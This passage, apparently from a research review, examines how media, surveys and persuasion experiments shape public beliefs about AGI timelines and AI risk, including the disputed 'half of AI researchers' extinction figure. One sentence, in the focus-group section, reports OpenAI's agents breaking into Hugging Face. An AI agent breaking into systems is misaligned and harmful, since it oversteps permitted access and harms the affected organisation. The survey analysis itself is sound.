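If researchers trust their own evidence whenever the earlier announcements cancel out, a cascade starts as soon as one answer leads by two. The first two researchers are both wrong with probability ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9 and both right with probability 4/9. If they disagree, the process starts over, so the group ends up in a false cascade one time in five. If 101 researchers instead wrote down their views in private, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

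The group is right the other four times out of five, so a claim about AGI that spread through copying may still be true. Cascades are also fragile because they rest on so little evidence. A convincing public test can quickly reverse one, at least when the claim is testable.

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein added two mechanisms in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, so each vivid story makes a danger seem more probable, which leads to more stories. People also adjust what they say to protect their reputations, so someone who doubts the popular view may keep quiet, which makes the view look even more popular. Kuran and Sunstein's examples include Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York state beside an old chemical dump, where they thought public fear far exceeded what the evidence supported. But they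 accepted that the same process can draw attention to a real danger that people have neglected.

Social pressure could discourage researchers from sharing either early or late forecasts for AGI. A researcher at a company that expects AGI by 2028 may not want to say 2050, and a university researcher whose colleagues regard AGI as marketing may not want to say 2028. Confidential surveys should reduce this problem, which is another reason to trust them over a feed, but they can't remove it because researchers read the same feeds as everyone else before they answer.

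### How 162 answers became "half of AI researchers"

In spring 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, known for criticizing social media, released a talk called *The AI Dilemma* on YouTube. They said three times in the talk that half of AI researchers believed humans had at least a 10% chance of going extinct because they could not control AI. Harris repeated the claim on NBC, on a podcast and in a Twitter thread illustrated with a crashed plane. It also appeared in a New York Times essay that Harris and Raskin wrote with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and in a Time essay by Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* traces how the claim spread and calls it false.

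The figure came from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents. Only 162 of them answered the question about losing control, and 81 of those gave a probability of 10% or more. Techdirt objects that 81 people can't represent a field of hundreds of thousands. Upcarta's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* puts the response rate at 4%, apparently by dividing 162 by the 4,271 people who received the survey.

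That calculation is wrong. AI Impacts gave each question to a random part of its sample to keep the survey short, so the other 576 respondents hadn't refused to answer. The survey's response rate was 17%. A random 162 people are enough to estimate the opinion of all the respondents to within about 8 percentage points. AI Impacts also asked other respondents similar questions, and repeated all the questions in 2023 with many more people.

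| The chance that people estimated | Answers in 2022 | Median in 2022 | Answers in 2023 | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar, through inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 51% |
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | not asked | – | 655 | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 38% |

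The finding that half of respondents put the chance at 10% or more held up when four times as many people answered the same question. The better criticism is that Harris used the question with the highest median. The other medians were 5%, which people who heard only the 10% figure would not have known. Harris's question asked about only one route to catastrophe, loss of control, so its answers should have been no higher than those to the question about AI advances in general. They were higher, which suggests that mentioning loss of control made it seem more likely.

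The claim also changed as it spread. The survey question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Harris's website mentioned only extinction, and so did Tegmark, who also left out the loss of control. In Harris's thread, the claim became a 10% chance that "EVERYONE DIES". AI Impacts says it doesn't know how many respondents had literal extinction in mind and suspects many did not.

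An accurate version would have been: "In a survey answered by 17% of the researchers contacted, about half of those asked said there was at least a 10% chance that humans would lose control of AI and die out or permanently lose power." That sentence is hard to fit on a slide. A reader who saw the short version in a talk, in the New York Times and in Time might also have thought that three sources confirmed it, but all three relied on one survey and two of them shared authors.

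A 2023 follow-up in the same series caused a similar dispute. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the questions' framing. The objection has some merit, since the answers vary a lot with the wording, but in every version more than a third of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

### Does perceived consensus change beliefs?

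A distorted picture of expert opinion matters more if people base their own beliefs on it. Psychologists who study climate change call this idea the gateway belief model. It holds that when people learn how many scientists agree, they first revise their estimate of the consensus, then their own beliefs and level of worry, and finally their support for action. In a typical experiment, participants guess what percentage of climate scientists think humans are causing climate change, read that the answer is 97%, and then estimate the percentage again. *The Gateway Belief Model* reports such an experiment on 6,301 Americans, and its results fit the predicted sequence.

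But the evidence is weaker that a change in perceived consensus then changes people's other beliefs and their support for action. Researchers assign the message at random, so they can be confident that it changes perceived consensus. Because they don't assign perceived consensus itself, people whose estimate rises a lot may be more trusting of scientists in general, which could also explain why their other beliefs change. *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (2017) reanalysed an earlier experiment and found that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action.

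A later experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries gives the clearest idea of how large these effects are. Telling people about the scientific consensus made their estimates of it more accurate by 0.47 standard deviations, a substantial effect. Their own beliefs about climate change moved by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations. Their worry moved by about 0.05, which could have been chance, and their support for public action did not directly change. The message moved a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 68th in what they thought scientists believed, but at most to the 54th in what they believed themselves.

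*Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* finds that the message corrects people's estimates even if one assumes that everyone who answered near 97% was only repeating the figure they had just read. Participants who answered exactly 97% also changed their own beliefs slightly more than others did, which isn't what one would expect if they were only repeating the number.

Feeds might also lower perceived consensus by showing false claims that scientists are divided. Van der Linden's *The Gateway (mis)Belief Model* examines this in two experiments on climate misinformation. In PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model*, van der Linden says the misinformation's effects on people's beliefs and emotions were less predictable than those of an accurate message. The two experiments are hard to compare because all participants in one had first read about the real consensus.

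Two experiments have applied the model to AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found that consensus messages raised perceived consensus, which was associated with more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. These were in turn associated with more support for AI research and more willingness to tell others about it. Beliefs mattered more among people who doubted that scientists can work together effectively, while hope mattered more among people with more faith in scientists' teamwork.

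The researchers planned their analysis in advance, which makes the result more credible. But the effects they report are indirect, through perceived consensus, so the weakness in the climate research also applies here. They also studied support for beneficial uses of AI, where people put up little resistance to a favourable message. Neither experiment was about when AGI will arrive.

If feeds work like the climate messages, a feed that badly distorts expert opinion would substantially change how much people think experts agree about AGI, but only slightly change their own estimates of when it will arrive. The effect on those estimates could be larger, because most people have heard about climate change for decades and few have a settled view on AGI. It could also be smaller, because people reading a feed don't see a clear percentage with a prompt to think about it.

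### Can there be a consensus message about AGI?

The climate messages cite a 97% consensus, and no view about AGI timelines has nearly that much support among experts. In surveys, AI researchers come closest to consensus on other subjects. In 2023, 86% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. A campaigner could honestly use either figure in a message.

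Hearing about smaller majorities can change perceptions too. In an experiment on nuclear power, researchers told some Americans that 65% of scientists favoured expanding it and told others how much support it had in one of the political parties. On average, people raised their estimates of support in the group they were told about by about 7 percentage points. But if 65% of scientists favour expansion, 35% don't, so the figure is a poor reason to treat the matter as settled.

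Reporting only the median forecast for AGI can make experts seem to agree more than they do. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" sounds like a consensus, but a group can have that median however much its members disagree. An honest message would have to include the spread of forecasts, and nobody knows how the public would react to it. In *Learning from and about scientists*, a survey experiment with 2,545 people, hearing that climate scientists agree made the scientists seem more credible, especially more skilled, and this credibility accounted for up to about 40% of the message's effect on belief. This suggests that news of disagreement among AI researchers might make them seem incompetent, even though competent people can be expected to disagree when forecasting something this uncertain.

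Saying that "experts disagree" can also mislead, because readers can easily take it to mean "there is nothing to worry about yet". The Forecasting Research Institute's figures imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), under a strict definition. A post could give that number alongside the 40% chance by 2050 and the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. It would tell readers much more than a post with a single date, but would probably get fewer reposts.

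## Does being told that AGI is near change people's views?

Researchers can test this with an information treatment, a survey experiment in which randomly chosen respondents read a message and then answer the same questions as respondents who did not read it. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the experiment closest to this question. They gave 2,440 US adults different dates for the arrival of "transformative AI" that could replace large numbers of workers.

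UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which three groups read that, according to experts, advances in machine learning and robotics could replace people in jobs from software engineering to nursing. The text gave the year as 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, while a control group read no timeline. All participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, rated how worried they were, and said which policies they supported.

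Which date people read made little difference, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about job loss or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a date, these people were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group but wanted the same policies. They also expected automation slightly sooner, though not by enough to matter.

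Oddly, only the people given the 2060 forecast were significantly more worried about losing their jobs than the control group. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. That is plausible, and doubts about the 2026 forecast were justified, since AI has not replaced most teachers and nurses this year. But the difference between the dates could also be due to chance. Each group had about 610 people, and by the rule of thumb used earlier for feed experiments, comparing two groups of that size reliably detects only effects of about 0.16 standard deviations or more. An effect of 0.12, the size of the effect on political attitudes in the X experiment, could easily have been significant for one date and not for the others.

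The questions were also about jobs, which people know a lot about. A paralegal might accept that human-level AI will arrive by 2030 and still think their firm would take another ten years to replace its staff. If the message changed such people's predictions of when AGI will arrive, their answers about jobs would not have shown it. Menon and Zhang call beliefs about automation "stubborn", but their survey can't show whether individuals hold stable views, because each person answered only once.

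### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

Most other experiments test warnings about what advanced AI might do, without giving dates. Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All participants were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

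Each treatment group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about either the existential risks, the immediate harms or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in tone. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. The adjusted P values allow for the many hypotheses that the researchers tested. By convention, a value below 0.05 means that chance is unlikely to explain the result.

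| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
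| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they occur | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The warnings made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read. The only result that supports the critics, a fall of 0.42 in the expected impact of immediate harms, narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third experiment found a small rise instead.

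Another survey, *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2*, suggests why. People who agreed that AI poses significant danger also tended to agree with statements about its ethical problems. Average agreement with these statements was 1.4 on a scale from −3 to +3, but fell to 1.0 when the wording contrasted these problems with "speculative" risks.

This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make readers care less about bias. It doesn't settle the whole argument, though, because people can raise all their ratings on a questionnaire at once, while a parliamentary committee has limited time and may have less left for biased hiring software if it spends an afternoon on superintelligence.

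### Forecasts, arguments and incidents

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages warning about AI on 1,063 US adults in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

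This method ranks messages against each other but doesn't show whether any of them changes minds. Suppose a message about jobs makes 10% of readers more willing to sign a petition, and one about extinction does the same for 8%. The extinction message could rank last even though it works nearly as well. It could also rank last if the figures were 2% and zero. The study can't distinguish these cases because it had no control group and didn't record what people thought beforehand.

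Trippenbach and colleagues belong to organisations that want the public to demand AI regulation, and they conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. But participants in their focus groups, though they cared a lot about jobs, rarely connected the risk to politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Less than a year later, Jacob Coxon's resignation thread about extinction had 169 million views, so the subject can attract attention, even if most people would pick another message from a list.

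The details of an argument matter too. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts asked people for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe before and after they read one argument for worrying about it. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. AI Impacts found that appealing to expert opinion worked worst. The arguments that worked best were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people misusing powerful tools or events moving too fast.

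Focus groups in the summer of 2026 also responded weakly to authority. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The July version cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August version, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and both sides now took catastrophic risks more seriously.

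Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, including an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction. A few focus groups without a control group can't show which change made the difference, but the most likely one is the Hugging Face story. Respondents could dismiss the executives' warnings as guesses about the future, but the break-in had already happened.

A small experiment about Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another while humans mostly watch, had a similar result. In *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media*, 170 Americans read a short article about either such networks or AI applications designed to serve people. Those who read about the networks saw AI as more of an existential threat and felt more anxious about it. Most of the effect came from heavy users of AI tools.

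With about 85 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.43 standard deviations or more. Studies this small often overestimate the significant effects they find, and the finding about heavy users comes from even fewer people. The comparison article may also have reassured its readers, which would widen the gap without anyone becoming more afraid. Still, the article on AI networks was news about existing technology, and it raised fears about the future. A post about something AI has just done might shift people's AGI timelines in the same way, but neither Engagious nor the Moltbook experiment tested that.

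### Real videos and a live talk

Few studies have used the kind of material people actually see, and the most relevant one is old. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes how Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise awareness of such risks, showed each of 500 American and Dutch people one real news article or video. The videos included one by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's fear of AI. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

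Participants answered the same question shortly before and after watching or reading, and there was no control group. They could easily guess that the researchers hoped for a higher number. Otto also reports that awareness rose in 40% of participants on a second measure, which asked them to list possible causes of extinction. That figure counts only people who added AI to their list or moved it up. Some people would do this by chance, so the figure would be above zero even if the videos had no effect.

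A newer experiment casts doubt on whether video itself is more powerful than text. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared a realistic AI-generated video with written versions of a scenario about international relations. The video did not produce the strongest emotional responses, although the researchers had expected it to. Georgiadis's videos may have done better because of who appeared in them or what they said.

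The Harvard study covers much longer exposure. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote about the danger of superintelligence. He talked for 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50% to 70%.

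The median's rise from 50% to 70% makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so "50%" means 40–60% and "70%" means 60–80%. The median is the 45th of the 89 answers in order of size, so it jumps 20 points if that one answer moves into the higher range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

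How much people's views changed depended on how familiar they already were with the subject. The table leaves out one person who had never heard of it.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
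| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers seem to have learned the most, while people who already knew the arguments had less reason to change their views. But respondents reported their familiarity only after the event. Someone who was strongly affected by the talk might have concluded that they had known little before, which would create the same pattern. Only two experts lowered their estimates, too few to suggest that experts in general would.

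People who attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are also unlike the public. Their median estimate was 50% when they arrived, compared with 5% for AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023, though the Harvard attendees had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who answered the first survey did not answer the second. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to leave or ignore the second survey, the measured rise would be too large.

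The surveys were about an hour apart, so outside news can't explain the change. But there was no control group, and people might have raised their estimates to please a speaker they had just applauded, or because they had spent an hour thinking about the question. A comparison audience that spent the same hour with a speaker who thinks AI is safe would help separate the effect of Soares's arguments from these other effects. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk, although the anonymous survey and full results make the study easier to judge.

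Longer exposure did not clearly have a larger effect. Georgiadis's participants raised their average estimate by 6.8 points after a single article or video, slightly more than Harvard attendees did after an hour with Soares. The comparison is only a rough one because the two audiences began with very different views.

### Why worry moves more easily than policy views

In these studies, a short message usually has some effect on how dangerous people say AI is, but little or no measurable effect on what they want governments to do. There is less evidence on timelines. Only Menon and Zhang tested a date, and they found a very small change in when people expected automation. The AI specialists in Field's survey also kept their views after a short reading.

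Part of the explanation is that both the messages and the questions that follow are about danger. A reader who has never estimated the chance of extinction can easily use the message as a guide. People answer policy questions partly from opinions about taxes, welfare and government that they have held for years. Participants in Engagious' focus groups supported six specific AI policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, so making them more worried would not have increased support much.

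Effects shrink between seeing a post and believing it, and they shrink again between worry and policy views. If a message increases worry by 0.1 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of extra worry increases support for a policy by 0.3, support will rise by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 standard deviations. Menon and Zhang would have needed about 29 times as many people to detect that reliably. Their result rules out a large change in policy views but is only weak evidence against a small one.

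Making a risk feel personal does not reliably change people's views. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants worked with an AI to imagine how a distant policy risk might affect their own lives. In two experiments, this made the risk feel closer than an expert-written description did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The effect on attitudes was less dependable, and was larger for a policy on satellites than for science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. If that is because people had weaker opinions about satellites, AGI may be more like satellites than like science funding.

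The science-funding scenario included a fixed wait of 14 months, which helped people picture the consequences but also gave them a specific claim to reject. A forecast of AGI by a particular year has the same drawback, which may be why Menon and Zhang's earliest date did not work better than the later ones.

Some studies report large effects on policy views. In a small pilot by Noah Wilson, people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, and 56% then said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal AI regulation. But asking people whether a text changed their mind encourages them to say yes. Menon and Zhang avoided this problem by comparing the answers of people who had read different texts.

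People's decisions may be a better measure of their beliefs than their survey answers. For example, someone who gives up a coding course after reading a forecast has shown more conviction than someone who moves a slider on a questionnaire. *Anticipating AI* (Fossett, 2026) is a registered trial of how beliefs about AI progress affect decisions about what to learn. Its planned end date is September 2026.

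### What a feed adds to a single message

People in a survey experiment have to read a message once, usually from a source they don't know. On a feed, they can scroll past the same message, but if they are interested, they may be shown many more like it. In 1977 the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino found that people rated statements as more likely to be true when they had seen them before, even without new evidence.

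Repeated posts could change a reader's views much more than a single post, as a rough model illustrates. Suppose each post about imminent AGI raises a reader's estimate of its probability by 2 percentage points, and half of any increase wears off within a week. With one post a week, the reader's estimate just after each post will eventually be about 4 points above where it started (2 + 1 + 0.5 + …). With one a day, it will be about 21 points above. The second figure is surely too high, because the fiftieth similar post adds less than the first, but an experiment that tests one message could still badly underestimate the effect on a regular reader.

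There is little direct evidence on such long exposure. At Harvard, people who had heard a great deal about the subject did not arrive with significantly higher estimates than those who had heard a little, as one would expect them to if years of reading steadily made people more worried. But everyone there had chosen to attend, so the newcomers may already have been unusually worried. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* surveyed the wider public and counted how many people named AI when asked to list three possible causes of human extinction. A later survey by the same group put the figure at 34%. Repeated warnings could explain that rise, but AI also became much more capable over the same period.

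Followers also know who is speaking, and may have read that person's posts for years and judged how reliable they are. An experiment with an unnamed expert can't reproduce this. It is hard to tell how much a famous name helps. One reader of Georgiadis's results suggested that Hawking's reputation explained the success of the CNN clip, but another pointed out that most of the clip was an interview with the filmmaker James Barrat, and that an article mainly about Hawking had no unusual effect.

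On a platform, people also see how many others approve of a post. In a 2013 experiment on a news site, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments one extra upvote as soon as they appeared. Those comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average. The experiment measured whether people approved of comments, not whether they believed them, so it can't show whether 200,000 likes would make a claim about AGI more convincing.

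Replies to a post could push readers' views in the opposite direction. When AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument for worrying about AI, 21 people lowered their estimates of the risk, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them, according to *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Many of those who became less worried still said the argument was fairly compelling. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments, and estimates rose overall. The first group was small, but if the result holds more widely, a viral warning about AGI could leave its readers less worried when the top replies are good rebuttals.

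Arguing with a chatbot can also change people's views. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), chatbots argued against people's political views and moved their attitudes 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the other side. If someone asks a chatbot under a post whether AGI is really close, the reply may shift their view similarly, in whichever direction the chatbot argues.

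The best-known recent videos about AGI combine many of these features, but they are not experiments. 80,000 Hours made a documentary about AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI companies build superintelligence within a few years, and it has more than 10 million views. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* reports that 97.3% of its YouTube ratings were likes and quotes viewers who praised the lighting. To find out whether the video shortened anyone's timeline, its makers would have had to ask viewers, before they watched and again some weeks later, when they expected AGI to arrive.

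## Do people who follow more AI coverage expect AGI sooner?

People who follow technology news tend to expect more from future technology, but it is much harder to show that the news causes those expectations. Researchers can randomly assign people a single message but not years of reading, so they ask what people watch and read, and check whether the answers correlate with people's beliefs.

### Cultivation theory

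Much of this research builds on a theory about television. In the 1970s the communication researcher George Gerbner argued that heavy viewers gradually come to think the real world resembles the one on screen. Television showed far more violence than most viewers ever experienced. According to Sestir, frequent viewers overestimated how common violent crime was and how likely they were to be victims, and they trusted other people less.

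Researchers call a change in what people believe about the world, such as how much crime there is, a first-order effect. A change in attitudes, such as trust, is a second-order effect. Coverage that leads people to expect AGI by 2030 would have a first-order effect, and coverage that makes them afraid of AI would have a second-order effect. Coverage could have either effect without the other.

Researchers have found small links between media use and beliefs. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2021), in *Television, Continuity, and Change*, combined 406 samples from five decades of television research and found an average effect size of 0.107, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Their later review, *Cultivation and social media* (2023), found 0.123 across 66 samples. If people's AGI timelines had a standard deviation of 20 years, a link of 0.123 would mean that someone whose exposure is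 one standard deviation above average expects AGI about two and a half years sooner than average (0.123 × 20). In the 2023 review, effects were larger in studies of exposure to specific content than in studies of general social media use, so asking how long people spend on YouTube, without asking what they watch, probably misses much of the link.

Cultivation theory also assumes that the medium presents a fairly consistent picture, which AI coverage only partly does. *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, an analysis of British news, describes a persistent expectation that AI will spread widely through society, which journalists reinforce by the sources and comparisons they choose. But Defense One's *AI has a political problem* (2023) reports that left-leaning outlets were more sceptical of AI than right-leaning ones. After years of AI news, almost everyone might therefore believe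 that AI will matter but disagree about how good it is or when AGI will come.

### Surveys that ask about the future

*Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to this question. It examines how exposure to news and entertainment portrayals of AI relates to people's numerical estimates of AI development. It uses both halves of cultivation theory, and its subtitle refers to "diverging cognitive and emotional pathways" for the two kinds of media.

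Separating news from entertainment makes sense, because a film about a murderous robot could frighten viewers without persuading them that anyone will build one soon. But the distinction is hard to apply to social media, where a feed can show a film clip, a company's announcement and a joke about both within a minute, and a user may not remember later which was news. The study also measures only associations, so even a strong link between following AI news and expecting AGI soon would not show that the news caused the expectation.

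A survey of 1,015 US adults in February 2024 asked similar questions about two technologies that are much further from existing: uploading a human mind to a computer, and transforming other planets so that people can live on them. Respondents rated how likely people were to develop each one, on a scale from 0 to 3. Each one-point increase in how closely they followed science and technology news, also on a scale from 0 to 3, was associated with a rating 0.29 points higher for both technologies.

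Watching science fiction often did not directly predict either rating. Feeling immersed in it did, though the links were weaker (0.09 and 0.16).

These results are about whether a technology will arrive, not when, but they suggest that news followers would also be more inclined to believe in AGI. However, the figures for the brain and Mars technologies are identical even though news about the two has little in common, which is a reason to doubt that the coverage is responsible. The people who follow this news may simply be optimistic about technology in general and enjoy reading about it. Alternatively, coverage of both subjects may have been equally enthusiastic.

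In Sentience Institute's US survey of May to July 2023, exposure to stories about AI was among the most consistent predictors of a broad set of attitudes, including when people expected advanced AI to emerge. These stories can include anything from films to news, and exposure may not be a strong predictor of expected timelines in particular.

Sentience Institute's main survey also found that Americans reported seeing more stories about AI in 2023 than in 2021, and thought sentient AI was more likely within the next 100 years. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. It led to many more stories and also gave people something to try for themselves, so the two trends would probably have risen together even if the stories hadn't influenced anyone's beliefs.

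### How interest in AI can look like influence

People who already think AGI is close have more reason to read about it. This alone can create a large gap between when followers of AI news and everyone else expect AGI. Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 200 are interested in AI and expect AGI in 10 years, while the other 800 are not interested and expect it in 30. If 70% of the interested people and 10% of the rest follow AI news, and the news never changes anyone's mind, followers will still expect AGI in about 17 years on average, compared with about 28 for everyone else.

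- The 220 followers expect AGI in (140 × 10 + 80 × 30) ÷ 220 ≈ 17 years.
- The 780 others expect it in (60 × 10 + 720 × 30) ÷ 780 ≈ 28 years.

A survey would find that people who follow AI news expected AGI 11 years sooner, even though the news had no effect. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits would not remove the gap unless researchers also measured interest in AI.

Algorithmic feeds make this worse because what they show depends directly on each user's interests. Everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same articles, including ones on subjects they would never look up.

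People are also poor at reporting what they have seen, and few could say how many posts about AI appeared in their feed last month. Random errors in their answers make real effects look smaller. If the true correlation between exposure and timelines is 0.20, but only half of the variation in people's answers reflects real differences in exposure, the survey will show a correlation of about 0.14 (0.20 × √0.5). But the errors may not be random. People who worry about AI may remember more of the alarming posts they saw than people who are indifferent, which would make the link look stronger than it is.

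Two people who each spend two hours a day on YouTube may also see very different amounts of AI coverage, since one may watch interviews with the heads of AI companies and the other motorcycle repairs. *In AI We Trust* (Yang, Krause and colleagues, 2024) used a nationally representative US survey and found that the link between media diet and trust in the people and organisations responsible for managing AI differed significantly between liberals and conservatives. People with more of this trust were also more supportive of AI.

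If conservatives who followed more AI news expected AGI sooner, and liberals who followed more expected it later by the same amount, a survey that pooled the two groups could find no link between following AI news and AGI timelines.

### Asking the same people twice

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,936 US adults in March 2020 and reinterviewed 1,205 of them that autumn, which made it possible to study how their views changed. It measured support for AI on a five-point scale and adjusted for each person's support in March, so that someone who had been enthusiastic all along would not count as having been persuaded.

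People who followed technology news almost every day became 0.3 points more supportive on the scale than those who rarely did. Watching science fiction and talking about technology did not predict a change by themselves. Brewer and colleagues think the news made people more supportive because most of it was favourable. In a sample of coverage from those months, 55% of stories presented AI as a source of social progress and 33% as a danger that could get out of control.

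The study's more detailed model complicates this explanation. Among people who rarely watched science fiction or talked about technology, support barely changed with how much they followed the news (−0.01 points per step on the four-step news question). Among people who did both a few times a week, support rose by about 0.2 points with each step. Perhaps conversations and films help people make sense of the news. But people who read about technology, talk about it and watch films about it also care about it most, and they might have grown more supportive without reading anything.

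Respondents' answers were gloomier than the coverage. Asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI, 13% mentioned danger, 11% science fiction (often *The Terminator*), and 9% progress. People who followed technology news were more likely than others to mention danger, and also more likely to mention progress. The news may have given them more to say about AI without making them all more optimistic or all more pessimistic.

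### The Dutch ChatGPT panel

In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) also measured what the news contained. They wanted to know whether ChatGPT had caused a moral panic, a period of intense and mostly negative public alarm out of proportion to the threat. Older technologies, from radio to social media, had set off similar alarm.

Their Dutch panel had 1,212 people in early 2023 and 750 by the autumn. The researchers also collected 2,056 articles that mentioned ChatGPT, published between January and October 2023 in 17 print and online outlets. A language model labelled each sentence about ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative, and its labels matched a human's fairly well on a test of 100 sentences.

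To estimate how much ChatGPT news each person saw, they multiplied the number of days a week the person used an outlet by the number of articles it had published in the four weeks before the interview. They then added up the results for all outlets and took the logarithm, so that a few very heavy readers would not dominate:

exposure = ln(days per week on outlet 1 × its articles + days per week on outlet 2 × its articles + …)

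A hypothetical reader visits the website NU.nl every day and buys the newspaper *Trouw* once a week. If NU.nl published 15 articles on ChatGPT in those four weeks and *Trouw* published 20, the reader's score is ln(7 × 15 + 1 × 20) = ln(125) ≈ 4.8. To measure tone, the researchers also multiplied each term by how positive or negative the outlet's articles were.

News exposure did help people find out that ChatGPT existed. Among those who had not heard of it by the previous interview, the model predicts that 54% of people with fairly high exposure would have heard of it by the next one, compared with 45% of those with fairly low exposure. ("Fairly high" and "fairly low" mean one standard deviation above and below the average.)

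But the tone of the coverage had no detectable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse. Coverage that portrayed ChatGPT as powerful also didn't make people expect it to have a larger effect on society. The table shows the panel's average answers, with the last two rows covering only people who had heard of ChatGPT.

| 2023 | January–February | March–April | July–August | September–October |
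|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of ChatGPT | 56% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| Effect on society, from 1 (none) to 7 (large) | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.09 | 5.11 |
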